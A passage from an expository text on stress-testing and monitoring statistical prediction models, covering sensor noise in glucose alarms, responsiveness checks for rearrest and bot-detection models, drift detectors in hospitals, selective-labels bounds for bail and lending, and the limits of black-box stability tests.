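Leung and colleagues also added independent random noise to each reading, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of its value. Even 5% noise lowered the AUROC and caused many more false alarms. At a reading of 100 mg/dL, 5% noise gives each value a random error of about 5 mg/dL and the difference between two successive values an error of about 7 mg/dL, or 1.4 mg/dL per minute over five minutes. One of the study's criteria for highly variable glucose is a standard deviation above 1.2 in the rate of change, so the noise alone can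 make steady glucose look highly variable. Real sensor errors probably persist from one reading to the next, in which case this test exaggerates the problem. Still, an error of about 5 mg/dL reduced performance far more when it was random than when it was constant, so an evaluator needs to know both the size and the pattern of likely errors.

### Whether predictions change when they should

The glucose model's predictions should stay the same when only the sensor is wrong, but other predictions should change with the inputs. For example, a person with no criminal record should usually get a lower predicted risk of rearrest than someone of the same age with a long record. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check whether predictions change as they should for any model, including one whose formula is secret.

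The evaluator first lists which features can change, in which direction and in what combinations. For instance, age cannot go down, and a person with no prior arrests cannot have a prior felony. The evaluator can also include the effects of one change on other features, such as the extra links that come with posting more on a social network. A program then draws random changes that obey these rules and calculates the share that lead to the desired prediction, which is called the prediction's responsiveness.

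If at least a share τ of all permitted changes would alter the prediction, the probability that n randomly chosen changes all fail to do so is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% after 29 failures for τ = 0.1 and after 299 for τ = 0.01. By default, the method treats every permitted change as equally likely, so responsiveness does not measure how often people's predictions will change in real life.

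Cheon and colleagues applied the test to models that predict rearrest within three years of release, using records of 29,400 people from New York State. They let prior arrests fall to zero and participation in programmes rise, and held demographic and sentence-related features fixed. The prediction of rearrest was effectively fixed for 5,084 people, meaning that fewer than 1% of the permitted changes would alter it. The paper gives this as 17.3% of those predicted to be rearrested, but 5,084 is 17.3% of everyone in the data, so the true share is probably higher. Most of these predictions were no longer fixed when age at release and drug abuse were allowed to vary, which suggests that the model relied on those two features more than on criminal history. Periodic audits by third parties had missed a similar fault in a risk score from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. The score predicted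 that every male defendant under 21 would reoffend, whatever his record.

A prediction that would stay the same even if the defendant had a clean record can still be accurate, but a court may object to it. The test shows how a model weighs its features. It does not show how a defendant could get a better score, because nobody can erase past arrests.

Too much responsiveness is a problem when people want to avoid detection. In another experiment, Cheon and colleagues chose among 901 models that detect Twitter bots. They counted a prediction as open to gaming if the account's operator could change it by altering features they controlled.

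| How they chose the model | AUROC | Open to gaming, by the developer's check | Open to gaming, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring gaming | 0.763 | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Only features that accounts cannot change | 0.570 | 0% | 0% |
| Check with simplified rules | 0.754 | 0% | 57.1% |
| Check with the full rules | 0.727 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The full check identified a model that was much harder to game and only slightly less accurate. The simplified rules misdescribed what accounts could change, which made a vulnerable model look completely safe. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under several plausible sets of rules, which is sensible because a stress test has its own assumptions.

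### Finding where a logistic model fits badly

A model with the wrong shape can do well on average and fail when the mix of patients changes, as the straight line fitted to patients aged 40 and 60 did at age 80. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a model's errors are larger than chance would produce. The classical tests give a verdict on the whole model. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, present a test for logistic regression that also locates the errors. It has four steps:

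1. Choose the two features with the strongest effects, rank the patients on each, and divide each ranking into sixths. This gives a grid of 36 cells.
2. In each cell, subtract the expected number of outcomes from the actual number and divide by the standard deviation that chance would produce. Suppose a cell has 250 patients, each with a predicted risk of death of 10%. The model expects 25 deaths, give or take 4.7, so 40 deaths would give a value of 3.2.
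3. Turn the grid into one score with a small neural network, which the researchers trained once on simulated errors and then froze.
4. Simulate new outcomes from the fitted model 199 times, refit the model each time and recalculate the score. If the real score is higher than nearly all the simulated ones, the model fits badly.

Ebrahim and colleagues tried their test on 8,873 hospital inpatients from an American study called SUPPORT. A logistic regression with a straight-line term for each feature failed. The grid showed that very low and very high blood pressure and breathing rates were both dangerous, which a straight line cannot represent. The problem did not show up in a calibration curve because the curve groups patients by predicted risk. Patients with extreme blood pressure, whose predictions are too low, can share a group with patients whose predictions are too high, and the errors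 cancel. When the researchers repeatedly split the data in two, their test rejected the model every time, while a test based on the calibration curve passed it in nearly every split.

The grid covers only two features at a time, and the test misses errors that cancel out within a cell. The neural network may also matter less than it appears to, because a simple chi-square statistic from the same grid did about as well on an existing benchmark. The strongest rival method detected more faults on that benchmark, but it took almost ten hours on the SUPPORT data, compared with 13 seconds for the new test.

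The test also works on a finished model at a new hospital without refitting, so it could be a useful addition to external validation. It would help show whether poor calibration affects everyone or only certain groups.

### The upkeep of testing tools

Developers can use free software for some of this work, but much of it gets little maintenance. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub and found 28 tools for testing robustness. On 21 January 2026, five were active, meaning that someone had changed the main code in the previous 180 days. Of the rest, 22 were inactive and one had been archived by its owners. The estimated median time from a tool's first change to inactivity was 41 months, and only about 30% were still active after five years. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was maintained.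 For example, CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars from GitHub users but was inactive.

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work well. However, it may stop running when the software it depends on changes, or lack newer attacks. For hospitals and lenders, a bigger limitation may be that few of the tools are designed for problems like a badly calibrated sensor. Of the kinds of attack they support, 89% are evasion attacks, in which an opponent alters an input to fool a trained model, and the largest group of tools is for deep learning. Hospitals can simulate a badly calibrated sensor without special software, for example by adding 20 mg/dL to a column of readings.

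### How a shift detector works

Once a model is in use, its inputs are available immediately, but outcomes may take weeks to confirm. Many monitoring systems therefore track only inputs or predictions. They compare recent cases with a reference sample, usually from the training data, and raise an alert when the difference passes a limit.

One common measure of the difference is the population stability index. An analyst divides a feature into bins, often ten that each hold a tenth of the reference sample, and calculates

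PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of recent cases. This is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction. By convention, an index below 0.10 counts as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and anything above 0.25 as a substantial one.

Suppose patients are split into ten equal age groups, and the oldest group grows from a tenth of patients to a fifth while the others shrink equally. The population stability index is 0.08, which counts as stable. But a model that underestimates risk in the oldest group now does so for twice the share of patients.

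The conventional limits are also the same regardless of the number of cases. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the index averages about 9/n for n recent patients from an unchanged population. For 50 patients that is 0.18, which counts as a "moderate shift" even though it is due entirely to chance. Significance tests account for sample size, but an analyst who tests 91 features at the 5% level every week should expect four or five false alerts each time.

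In *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the index to a model that predicts death among patients with sepsis and heart injury. They trained the model on 1,226 patients from the MIMIC-IV intensive care records, then tested it on 962 from MIMIC-III, an earlier collection from the same centre, and on 280 from a hospital in Nanjing. They report minimal shift for MIMIC-III and substantial shift for Nanjing. The AUROC was also lower in Nanjing, at 0.758 compared with 0.819.

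The predictions were too high even where the index suggested little change. In MIMIC-III, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 35%. Much of this error was already present in cross-validation on the training data, where a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to about 40%. This was probably because the training procedure gave deaths extra weight. The index compares new data with old, so it cannot detect a fault that the model had from the beginning.

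The finding of minimal shift is hard to reconcile with the patients' organ failure scores, one of the model's eight features. The median score was 4 in MIMIC-IV and 7 in MIMIC-III. Judging by the quartiles Wang and colleagues report, the index for that feature should have been above 0.25.

### Harmless shifts and silent failures

The glucose study shows that the size of a shift can be only loosely related to its consequences. Leung and colleagues altered the readings and also selected parts of the test data with unusual glucose patterns or little sensor use. They measured each shift by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over all the features. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

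| Change | Average divergence | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose generally high | 0.009 | Sensitivity lower, AUROC higher |
| All readings 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | Sensitivity lower, AUROC almost unchanged |
| Glucose highly variable | 0.042 | Sensitivity higher, AUROC about the same |
| Sensor in use for 10–20% of the past week | 0.053 | No clear change |
| 5% random noise | 0.144 | AUROC lower, more false alarms |

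An alert limit of 0.03 would have missed both changes that caused more undetected hypoglycaemia, and it would have raised alerts for two changes that did little or no harm. No other limit would have separated the harmful changes from the harmless ones. (The divergence also depends partly on the number of cases, so small differences between rows mean little.)

Patchy sensor use did little damage to the model's predictions because they depend mainly on the current reading and its rate of change. The features that shifted most were weekly summaries, which have little influence on the predictions. A monitor that weights each feature's shift by its importance in the model would raise fewer pointless alerts.

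Weighting does not help when the risk changes but the inputs stay the same, as would happen if a hospital stopped sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care. A monitor that uses only admission records could not detect this change.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitoring system on the records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. The system monitors a neural network that predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

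The detector runs both groups of patients through a model and tests whether the distribution of the model's outputs differs between them, rather than comparing the 91 features directly. The researchers chose this design because it did best on artificial shifts. It ignores input changes that don't affect the predictions, which prevents many false alerts, but it can miss a change that should affect them and doesn't.

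The detector found shifts between age groups, between patients admitted from different sources, such as nursing homes, and between community and academic hospitals. At one hospital it also detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a sign of heart failure) and D-dimer (a sign of blood clots). It found no significant shift between men and women, or when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, which shows that a long comparison period can hide a short disruption.

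Some of the shifts coincided with large drops in model performance for particular patient groups. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. But a detected shift did not always lower the AUROC for every group. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older but rose by 0.07 for younger ones. Even for the younger patients, though, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are correct, fell by 0.26.

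Retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic, retraining after detected shifts raised the AUROC by 0.44 over that of a model that was never retrained. This figure is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model had ranked patients perfectly, the unchanged one would have had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance. An improvement is plausible, but its size needs confirmation.

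The more community hospital data the model was fine-tuned on, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. Training it for too long on recent patients also made it lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

### A change of diagnosis codes

If shifts in the data tend to accompany changes in a model's performance, a hospital could use them as an early warning. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) looked for this link in 239,246 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, from 2008 to 2019. The researchers first grouped the years by how similar their data were, without using any model. They then trained a separate model on each year to predict death in hospital, tested each model on all twelve years, and grouped the years again by the models' results.

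Grouping the years by their data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and grouping them by the sensitivity of one type of model gave nearly the same split, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The main cause was American hospitals' switch to a new version of the international diagnosis codes in 2015. Models did better on years that used the coding system they were trained on, even though the researchers had mapped both systems to common categories. The death rate stayed stable, so tracking deaths alone would not have revealed the problem.

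Nearly all the comparisons were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.02 or 0.03, but the test treats twelve consecutive years as independent. If two series each break once at a random point between 2008 and 2019, the breaks fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. Dates in MIMIC-IV are also accurate only to within a year, although the conclusions held when the researchers used three-year periods. The new codes make a real link very plausible, but one break is too little evidence that a detector would give useful warning of the next.

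### A monitor with a false assumption

Some methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy, or correct its predictions, without any outcomes from the new period. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, tested several of them on models that detect attacks on computer networks. They trained the models on traffic from 2017 and applied them to traffic from 2018, then swapped the years.

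One correction estimates how common each type of traffic has become. It starts with each type's share of the training data, uses Bayes' rule to adjust every prediction to the current shares, and averages the adjusted predictions to get new shares. It repeats the adjustment and averaging until the shares settle. The method assumes pure label shift, in which the shares change but each type looks the same as before.

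That assumption was false because the attackers had changed their tools. Many of the 2018 attacks resembled harmless traffic from 2017, so the model gave them a high probability of being harmless. This raised the estimated share of harmless traffic, and the correction then pushed still more predictions toward harmless. The estimated share was 0.75, further from the true share of 0.285 than the uncorrected training share of 0.449. The average F1 score fell from 0.32 to 0.30 after the correction, and from 0.37 to 0.22 in the reverse experiment.

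Ahmed and colleagues suggest testing the assumption that only the shares have changed by comparing the estimated share with the true share. A large error is evidence that something else has changed too. The test requires at least a rough measurement of the true share from a random sample.

Estimates of accuracy were also too optimistic. If a model was right about 95% of old cases, one popular method finds the confidence level that 95% of its old predictions exceeded. It then uses the share of new predictions above that level as the estimate of new accuracy. This method estimated the original model's accuracy at 96%, but it was actually 49%. The researchers had also produced a variant that labelled all the traffic harmless with near-total confidence. The method estimated its accuracy at 100%, although the variant detected no attacks. A second method, which checks how often two models agree,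 also gave this variant a high estimate because another model had failed in the same way.

One statistic, the abstention rate, did give a warning in all twelve trials. Conformal prediction lists every class whose probability passes a cut-off, and the researchers set the cut-offs so that the list would contain the true class for 90% of old cases. The model abstains unless the list contains exactly one class. Abstentions rose from roughly 10% of cases to an average of 84% on the 2018 traffic and 54% in the reverse experiment.

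Ahmed and colleagues recommend abstentions as the main warning sign when outcomes are unavailable. But all twelve trials involved severe shifts between the same two datasets, so they do not show how often a harmless shift would set off the same warning. The model was also not reliably correct when it did not abstain. It got 98% of those cases right in 2018, but only 42% in the reverse experiment. And if new attacks looked exactly like ordinary traffic, the abstention rate would not rise.

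### A procedure for one model

Suppose a hospital plans to use a sepsis alarm that catches 60% of septic patients, like the one at the University of Michigan. The hospital first lists the assumptions behind that figure and decides on the lowest sensitivity it would accept, say 50%. For each assumption, it chooses a test, a limit and a response. The limits below are illustrations.

| Assumption | Test | Limit | Response if the result passes the limit |
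|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometers read as they did in training | Before use, raise and lower all temperatures by 0.5°C | Sensitivity below 50% | Add a check on the devices before starting |
| Blood counts arrive as quickly as before | Before use, delay the results by two hours | Sensitivity below 50% | Show no score until the count arrives |
| Doctors order tests for the same kinds of patients | Before use, find the worst-case subgroup; in use, count orders weekly | Ordering rate outside the range tested | Re-evaluate the model on recent patients |
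| The mix of patients is similar | In use, calculate the stability index monthly | Above 0.25 for any major feature | Check performance in the groups that have grown |
| The same features carry the same risk | In use, review patients' charts | Alarm caught fewer than 50 of the last 100 septic patients | Switch off the alarm and return to earlier practice until the cause is clear |

The chart review is more reliable when it includes more septic patients. With 100 septic patients, the review will wrongly trigger a shutdown about 2% of the time if the alarm still catches 60% of cases. If sensitivity has fallen to 45%, the review will detect the drop about 82% of the time. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, finding 100 septic patients takes about 2,400 visits, so a small hospital may have to wait many months. Reviewers also have to look for sepsis among patients who triggered no alarm, or they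 won't find the cases the alarm missed.

The hospital should write down the limits and responses before it sees any results, because once staff depend on an alarm, it is easy to find reasons why 48% is close enough to the limit. The hospital should also name the person who can switch the alarm off.

An alert about test orders or the mix of patients is a reason to check recent outcomes, but does not by itself justify retraining the model. If the check leads to retraining, the hospital needs to repeat the tests in the table on the new model before staff rely on it.

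## What the data cannot settle

Sometimes outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision, a problem researchers call selective labels. A court cannot observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed a hearing, and a lender cannot observe whether an applicant who never got a loan would have defaulted. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the new records have the same gap. A hospital, by contrast, can review charts to find the sepsis cases that its alarm missed.

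Suppose judges released 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those 600, or 20%, failed to appear. If all 400 detained defendants would have appeared, the overall failure rate would be 12%. If none of them would have, it would be 52%. The records are consistent with any rate in between, so narrowing the range requires an assumption about the detained defendants. Judges presumably detained those who seemed riskier. If the detained defendants would have failed to appear at between one and two times the rate of the released ones, that adds between 80 and 160 failures, and the overall rate would be between 20% and 28%.

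Judges notice things that the records omit, such as whether a defendant's family came to the hearing. Released and detained defendants with the same recorded features therefore probably differ in risk, though analysts often assume they don't.

### Bounds on a model's performance

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption of equal risk with a range. For defendants with features x, write μ₁(x) for the failure rate among the released, μ₀(x) for the unknown rate among the detained, and π₀(x) for the share detained. The overall risk is

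μ(x) = (1 − π₀(x)) × μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × μ₀(x).

The analyst chooses two numbers, a and b, and assumes that μ₀(x) lies between a × μ₁(x) and b × μ₁(x). Setting both to 1 gives the usual assumption. In the example, a is 1 and b is 2.

Any score that depends on the outcomes then has a range too. Suppose a model flags a quarter of the defendants as high-risk, among both the released and the detained:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
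|---|---|---|
| Released | 150 | 450 |
| Released and failed to appear | 60 | 60 |
| Detained | 100 | 300 |
| Detained and would have failed to appear | 40–80 | 40–80 |

Among released defendants, the model's sensitivity is 50% (60 out of 120). Among all defendants, it could be as high as 58% (140 out of 240) if the hidden extra risk belongs entirely to the flagged group, or as low as 42% (100 out of 240) if it belongs entirely to the unflagged group. If detention is associated with the same extra risk in both groups, sensitivity stays at 50% however large that extra risk is. So a court that wants to know the model's sensitivity should worry less about how risky the detained defendants are than about whether the model flags the risky ones.

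The error rate is 25% among released defendants and between 21% and 29% among all defendants. It is easier to bound than sensitivity because it is an average, so the analyst can pick the worst value of μ₀(x) separately for each kind of defendant. Sensitivity is a ratio, and an extra failure among flagged defendants raises both its numerator and its denominator. Rambachan and colleagues bound such ratios with linear-fractional programming, a standard optimisation method.

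### Loan applications at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. In the other cases, either the bank refused the application or the applicant declined the bank's terms.

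The researchers first built a cautious credit score that predicts the highest risk the assumptions allow, μ₁(x) × [1 + π₀(x) × (b − 1)]. With b = 2, an applicant with an apparent risk, μ₁(x), of 2% and a 90% chance, π₀(x), of not getting a loan has an upper limit of 3.8%. An applicant with an apparent risk of 3% and a 10% chance of not getting one has an upper limit of only 3.3%, so the cautious score reverses their ranking. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from an ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

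They then evaluated an ordinary score. Its AUROC was 0.637 if unfunded applicants carried the same risk as funded ones with the same features. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as those funded ones, the AUROC could be between 0.575 and 0.705. That range is wide for a fairly mild assumption. Many lenders would consider a score with an AUROC of 0.70 useful and one with 0.58 of little use.

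The average error was 0.143 for funded loans and between 0.138 and 0.182 for all applications with b = 2. Rambachan and colleagues call this a mean squared error, but it is almost certainly the square root of one. With a default rate of 2%, predicting 2% for everyone gives a mean squared error of about 0.02, whose root is 0.14. If unfunded applicants defaulted twice as often, the overall default rate would be about 3.3%, and the same calculation would give 0.18. Most of the range therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about how many people would default, rather than about how well the score separates those who would from those who wouldn't.

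The same point affects the comparison of income groups. The error was 0.169 for funded applicants with incomes below the median and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only when b reaches 1.69, so the errors can be equal only if some unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. But default rates of about 2.9% in the lower-income group and 1.9% in the higher-income group would produce this gap by themselves. The AUROC was slightly higher for the lower-income group (0.616 against 0.603), so there is little sign that the score ranks poorer applicants less well.

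Throughout the application, a was fixed at 1, which rules out the possibility that unfunded applicants are safer than funded ones. This is questionable because some applicants may have declined the bank's terms for a better rate from a competitor, and competitors presumably make their best offers to safe borrowers.

### Hidden causes, from smoking to heart catheters

A judge's unrecorded impression of a defendant is a hidden confounder, a factor that affects both a decision and the outcome but does not appear in the data. Sensitivity analysis recomputes a conclusion under a range of assumptions about such a factor. One of its best-known early uses was in the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. The British statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. Smoking itself could then be harmless, and collecting more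 data on smokers could not rule this out.

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how strong such a factor would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect, people without the gene have a cancer risk of c, and the gene adds g to it. If a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of nonsmokers carry the gene, the ratio of their risks is

(c + p₁g) / (c + p₀g),

which can never exceed p₁/p₀. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 5% of nonsmokers carried it, at least 45% of smokers would have to. If more than about 11% of nonsmokers carried it, no such gene could explain the figures. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. Nobody knew of a factor remotely like this, so the argument was strong even though it did not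 prove that no such factor existed.

Using risk models to compare treatments raises the same issue. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026), a paper on software for sensitivity analysis, gives an example from intensive care. Of 5,735 critically ill adults, 2,184 received a right heart catheter, a tube that measures pressures in the heart, within 24 hours. Hait fitted a logistic regression for death within 30 days and used it to predict every patient's risk with and without the catheter. The average predicted risk was 37.3% with the catheter and 31.0% without it. That is 6.3 more deaths for every 100 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 3.7 to 8.9. But doctors may have chosen the catheter for patients who were sicker than the records show.

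Hait calculated how strongly a hidden factor would have to raise the odds of death to reduce the difference to 2 per 100, or to remove it altogether:

| Share with the factor, catheter / no catheter | Odds ratio that leaves 2 deaths per 100 | Odds ratio that leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% | 14.0 | about 700 |
| 40% / 20% | 3.39 | 6.37 |
| 50% / 20% | 2.26 | 3.35 |

The answer depends heavily on how unevenly the factor is spread between the two groups, which is also unknown. It also depends on what the reader wants to conclude. In the middle row, an odds ratio of 2.86 is enough for the confidence interval to include zero, but removing the estimated effect requires one of 6.37.

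The robustness value summarises this in one number. After the regression has used all the recorded features, some variation remains in who gets a catheter and who dies. The robustness value is the share of both that a hidden factor would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. If the estimate is t standard errors from zero in a linear regression with d degrees of freedom (roughly the number of patients), the robustness value RV satisfies

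RV² / (1 − RV) = t² / d.

As the data grow, the squared t-statistic grows in proportion to the degrees of freedom, so the robustness value, like the s-value, settles at a fixed number. In a linear version of the catheter model that number is 0.062, so an unmeasured factor that explains 6.2% of the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome would be enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

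Few readers will know whether 6.2% is a lot, so a comparison with smoking may help. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain an observed association. For an observed risk ratio r, it is r + √(r(r − 1)). It is 1.70 for the catheter and about 17.5 for smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer, so a much weaker hidden factor could account for the evidence against the catheter.

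### Who chooses the range

The analyst chooses the range and cannot confirm from the records that it is right. A company that sells a credit score has a reason to prefer a narrow range, and its critics a wide one. It therefore seems best to report the value at which the conclusion changes, such as 1.69 in the bank data or 3.39 for the catheter, so that readers can judge whether a hidden difference of that size is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues recommend justifying any limits with knowledge of the field or additional data, and describe several ways to do this.

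A lender may know whether unfunded applicants defaulted on another debt, such as a credit card. Suppose that credit card and loan outcomes match for 90% of funded applicants with certain features, and that 5% of unfunded applicants with the same features default on a card. If the two outcomes would also match for 90% of these unfunded applicants, their loan default rate must be between 5% and 15%. The lender cannot verify this assumption from its records, but it may be easier to defend than a multiplier chosen from experience.

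Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which helps more. Suppose one lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 19% of all the defendants this judge sees are released and fail to appear. If the judge released everyone, between 19% and 29% would fail to appear. Because cases are assigned at random, the same range applies to all 1,000 defendants in the earlier example. Between 70 and 170 of the 400 detained would therefore have failed to appear if released, a rate 0.9 to 2.1 times that of the released defendants. This would be good support for the assumed range of one to two. The argument does not hold if the judge affects appearance in some other way, for example by ordering text message reminders.

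For the catheter, Hait compared the hidden factor with the recorded ones. The adjusted odds ratios of the recorded yes-or-no features ranged from about 0.7 to 1.4. A hidden factor like the most influential of these, a primary diagnosis of chronic lung disease, would reduce the difference only from 6.3 to 5.8 deaths per 100. Hait calls the comparison informal, and it could understate the effect of hidden factors. A doctor's overall impression of how ill someone is could easily matter more than any single entry in the record, and several hidden factors could act together.

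A lender can also observe some of the missing outcomes by funding a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This costs money, but it replaces an assumption with data. A court that released dangerous defendants at random would face much stronger objections.

### Two kinds of stability with different answers

Sometimes outcomes are missing for a whole place. Economists, for example, train a model to recognise burning crops in satellite images of one region, where surveyors have checked the fields, and then apply it to a region nobody has surveyed. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, describe two assumptions that would let a researcher estimate how common burning is in the new region:

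- **Outcome stability:** among fields that the model classifies in the same way, the share that are really burning is the same in both regions.
- **Measurement stability:** the model has the same error rates in both regions, so it detects the same share of burning fields and raises false alarms for the same share of the others.

When the model's output is the only feature, outcome stability is the covariate shift assumption and measurement stability is the label shift assumption.

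They give different answers from the same data. Take the two-group alarm, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. There, 47.1% of patients with an alarm are ill, and 2.4% of the others. Suppose the alarm goes off for 30% of patients at a new hospital, up from 17%. Under outcome stability, the share of patients who are ill is

0.30 × 47.1% + 0.70 × 2.4% = 15.8%.

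Under measurement stability, the share θ must satisfy 0.30 = 0.80θ + 0.10(1 − θ), which gives 28.6%. A hospital planning its number of beds would want to know which of the two assumptions is right, but it cannot tell from the alarm rate. At most one can be right, because together they would make the alarm rate 17%, not 30%. It is also possible that both are wrong.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of stability holds. The alarm is right for 89% of patients at the original hospital. Suppose it is right for only 87% at another. That is consistent with measurement stability if 29% of patients there are ill, and equally consistent with outcome stability if the share of patients with an alarm has risen to 21%. Dell and Rambachan make the same criticism of existing benchmarks for satellite models, which record how much performance drops between regions but not which of the two relations stayed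 the same.

The choice must therefore depend on how the data were generated. Measurement stability is more plausible when the outcome physically produces the signal, as burning crops produce smoke, though a new sensor or a new version of the model would break it. Outcome stability is more plausible when the model forecasts an outcome from things that precede it, as when it predicts poverty from phone records. This assumption would fail if anything else changed how common the outcome is among people with the same forecast.

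*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) uses measurement stability to estimate a programme's effect when nobody measured the outcome directly. Suppose a payment to farmers lowers the share of fields with detected smoke by 14 percentage points, and surveys elsewhere show that burning raises the chance of detection from 10% to 80%. The payment then reduced burning by 14/0.70, or 20 percentage points. This estimate is wrong if the new region is cloudier and the satellite misses more fires there.

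One way to try to avoid both assumptions is to compare several models. If at least three models do better than chance and make their errors independently, their pattern of agreement is enough to work out each one's error rates without checking any outcomes. But models that share training data and designs tend to make the same mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong together in 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 10% if their errors are identical. Orzack and Sober made this objection to Levins. Dell and Rambachan prefer to check a random sample from the new region wherever possible, and they report that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the model is reasonably accurate.

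### Certifying a training procedure

Other limits concern the procedure that produces a model rather than the model itself. They remain even when every outcome is recorded and future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied whether experiments can confirm that a procedure is algorithmically stable, meaning that leaving out one training case hardly changes its predictions. Their definition requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction for a new case changes by no more than ε. The evaluator may run the procedure as often as they like on real, resampled or invented data, but may not read its code. For any procedure and any distribution of cases, the test may certify an unstable procedure with probability at most α.

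Their theorem says that the probability of certifying a procedure that really is stable is then at most

α × [(1 − δ*) / (1 − δ)]^κ.

Here δ* is the true probability of a change larger than ε, and κ is roughly the number of separate training sets that the available data would fill. Suppose α is 5%, δ is 10%, and the procedure is perfectly stable (δ* = 0). With just enough data for one training set, the evaluator has at most a 5.6% chance of certifying it, barely above the 5% for an unstable procedure. With ten training sets, the chance is at most 14%. The upper limit reaches 100% only at about 29 training sets, which would be more than seven million visits for Mass General Brigham's sepsis model, trained on 250,000.

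In many cases, a simple test reaches this limit. The evaluator splits the data into separate training sets, fits a model to each with and without its last case, and counts how often the two models' predictions for a new case differ by more than ε. Resampling the data thousands of times cannot do better, because a procedure might work perfectly except when one particular value appears in the training data, and then produce nonsense. If the evaluator's data never contain that value, no experiment with them is likely to reveal the problem.

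The proof requires that features or outcomes can take infinitely many values, as exact measurements can. If they could take only finitely many, an evaluator could in principle try every possible dataset. That would take too long in practice, and *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to evaluators with limited computation. Knowing that the procedure always produces a simple formula, such as a straight line, barely helps, because its method of choosing the line could still be arbitrarily complicated.

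The theorem shows only that experiments cannot replace knowledge of the procedure. A hospital that reasonably rules out a hidden trap of this kind is relying on that knowledge. For some methods, such as nearest-neighbour prediction and ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small), mathematicians have proved stability directly. The bootstrap that Riley and Collins recommend is still a sensible way to look for instability, although a good result does not guarantee stability.

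Luo and Barber found a similar limit for accuracy in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. They distinguish between evaluating one fitted model and evaluating the procedure that produced it. A fitted model is easy to evaluate, however complicated it is. If it is wrong about 100 of 1,000 held-out patients, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on patients of that kind is between about 8% and 12%. The procedure is harder to evaluate because that means estimating the average loss of all the models it would produce from different training sets of the same size, and a single training set yields only one of them.

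Their theorems again cover black-box tests that must be valid for every procedure and every distribution, and again assume that the data can take infinitely many values. If the loss has no upper limit, as with log loss, the probability of certifying a good procedure never exceeds α, however much data the evaluator has. With a bounded loss, the probability can exceed α, but only when the evaluator has enough data for many training sets. Suppose a procedure has an average error rate of 10% and the evaluator wants to certify that it is below 15%, with α = 5%. Even with ten times as much data as one training set, the probability of certifying it is less than 10%.

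Luo and Barber prove that algorithmic stability, which should make a procedure produce similar models every time, helps with this problem only if it is extremely strong. With 1,000 training cases and the error rate as the loss, the same limit applies even if dropping one case can change whether the model is right for no more than 2 in 1,000 new patients. If stability is much stronger than that, all the fitted models perform almost identically, so testing one of them is enough. A similar limit applies to comparisons, so it is much harder to establish that one method generally beats another on some task than that one fitted model beats another.

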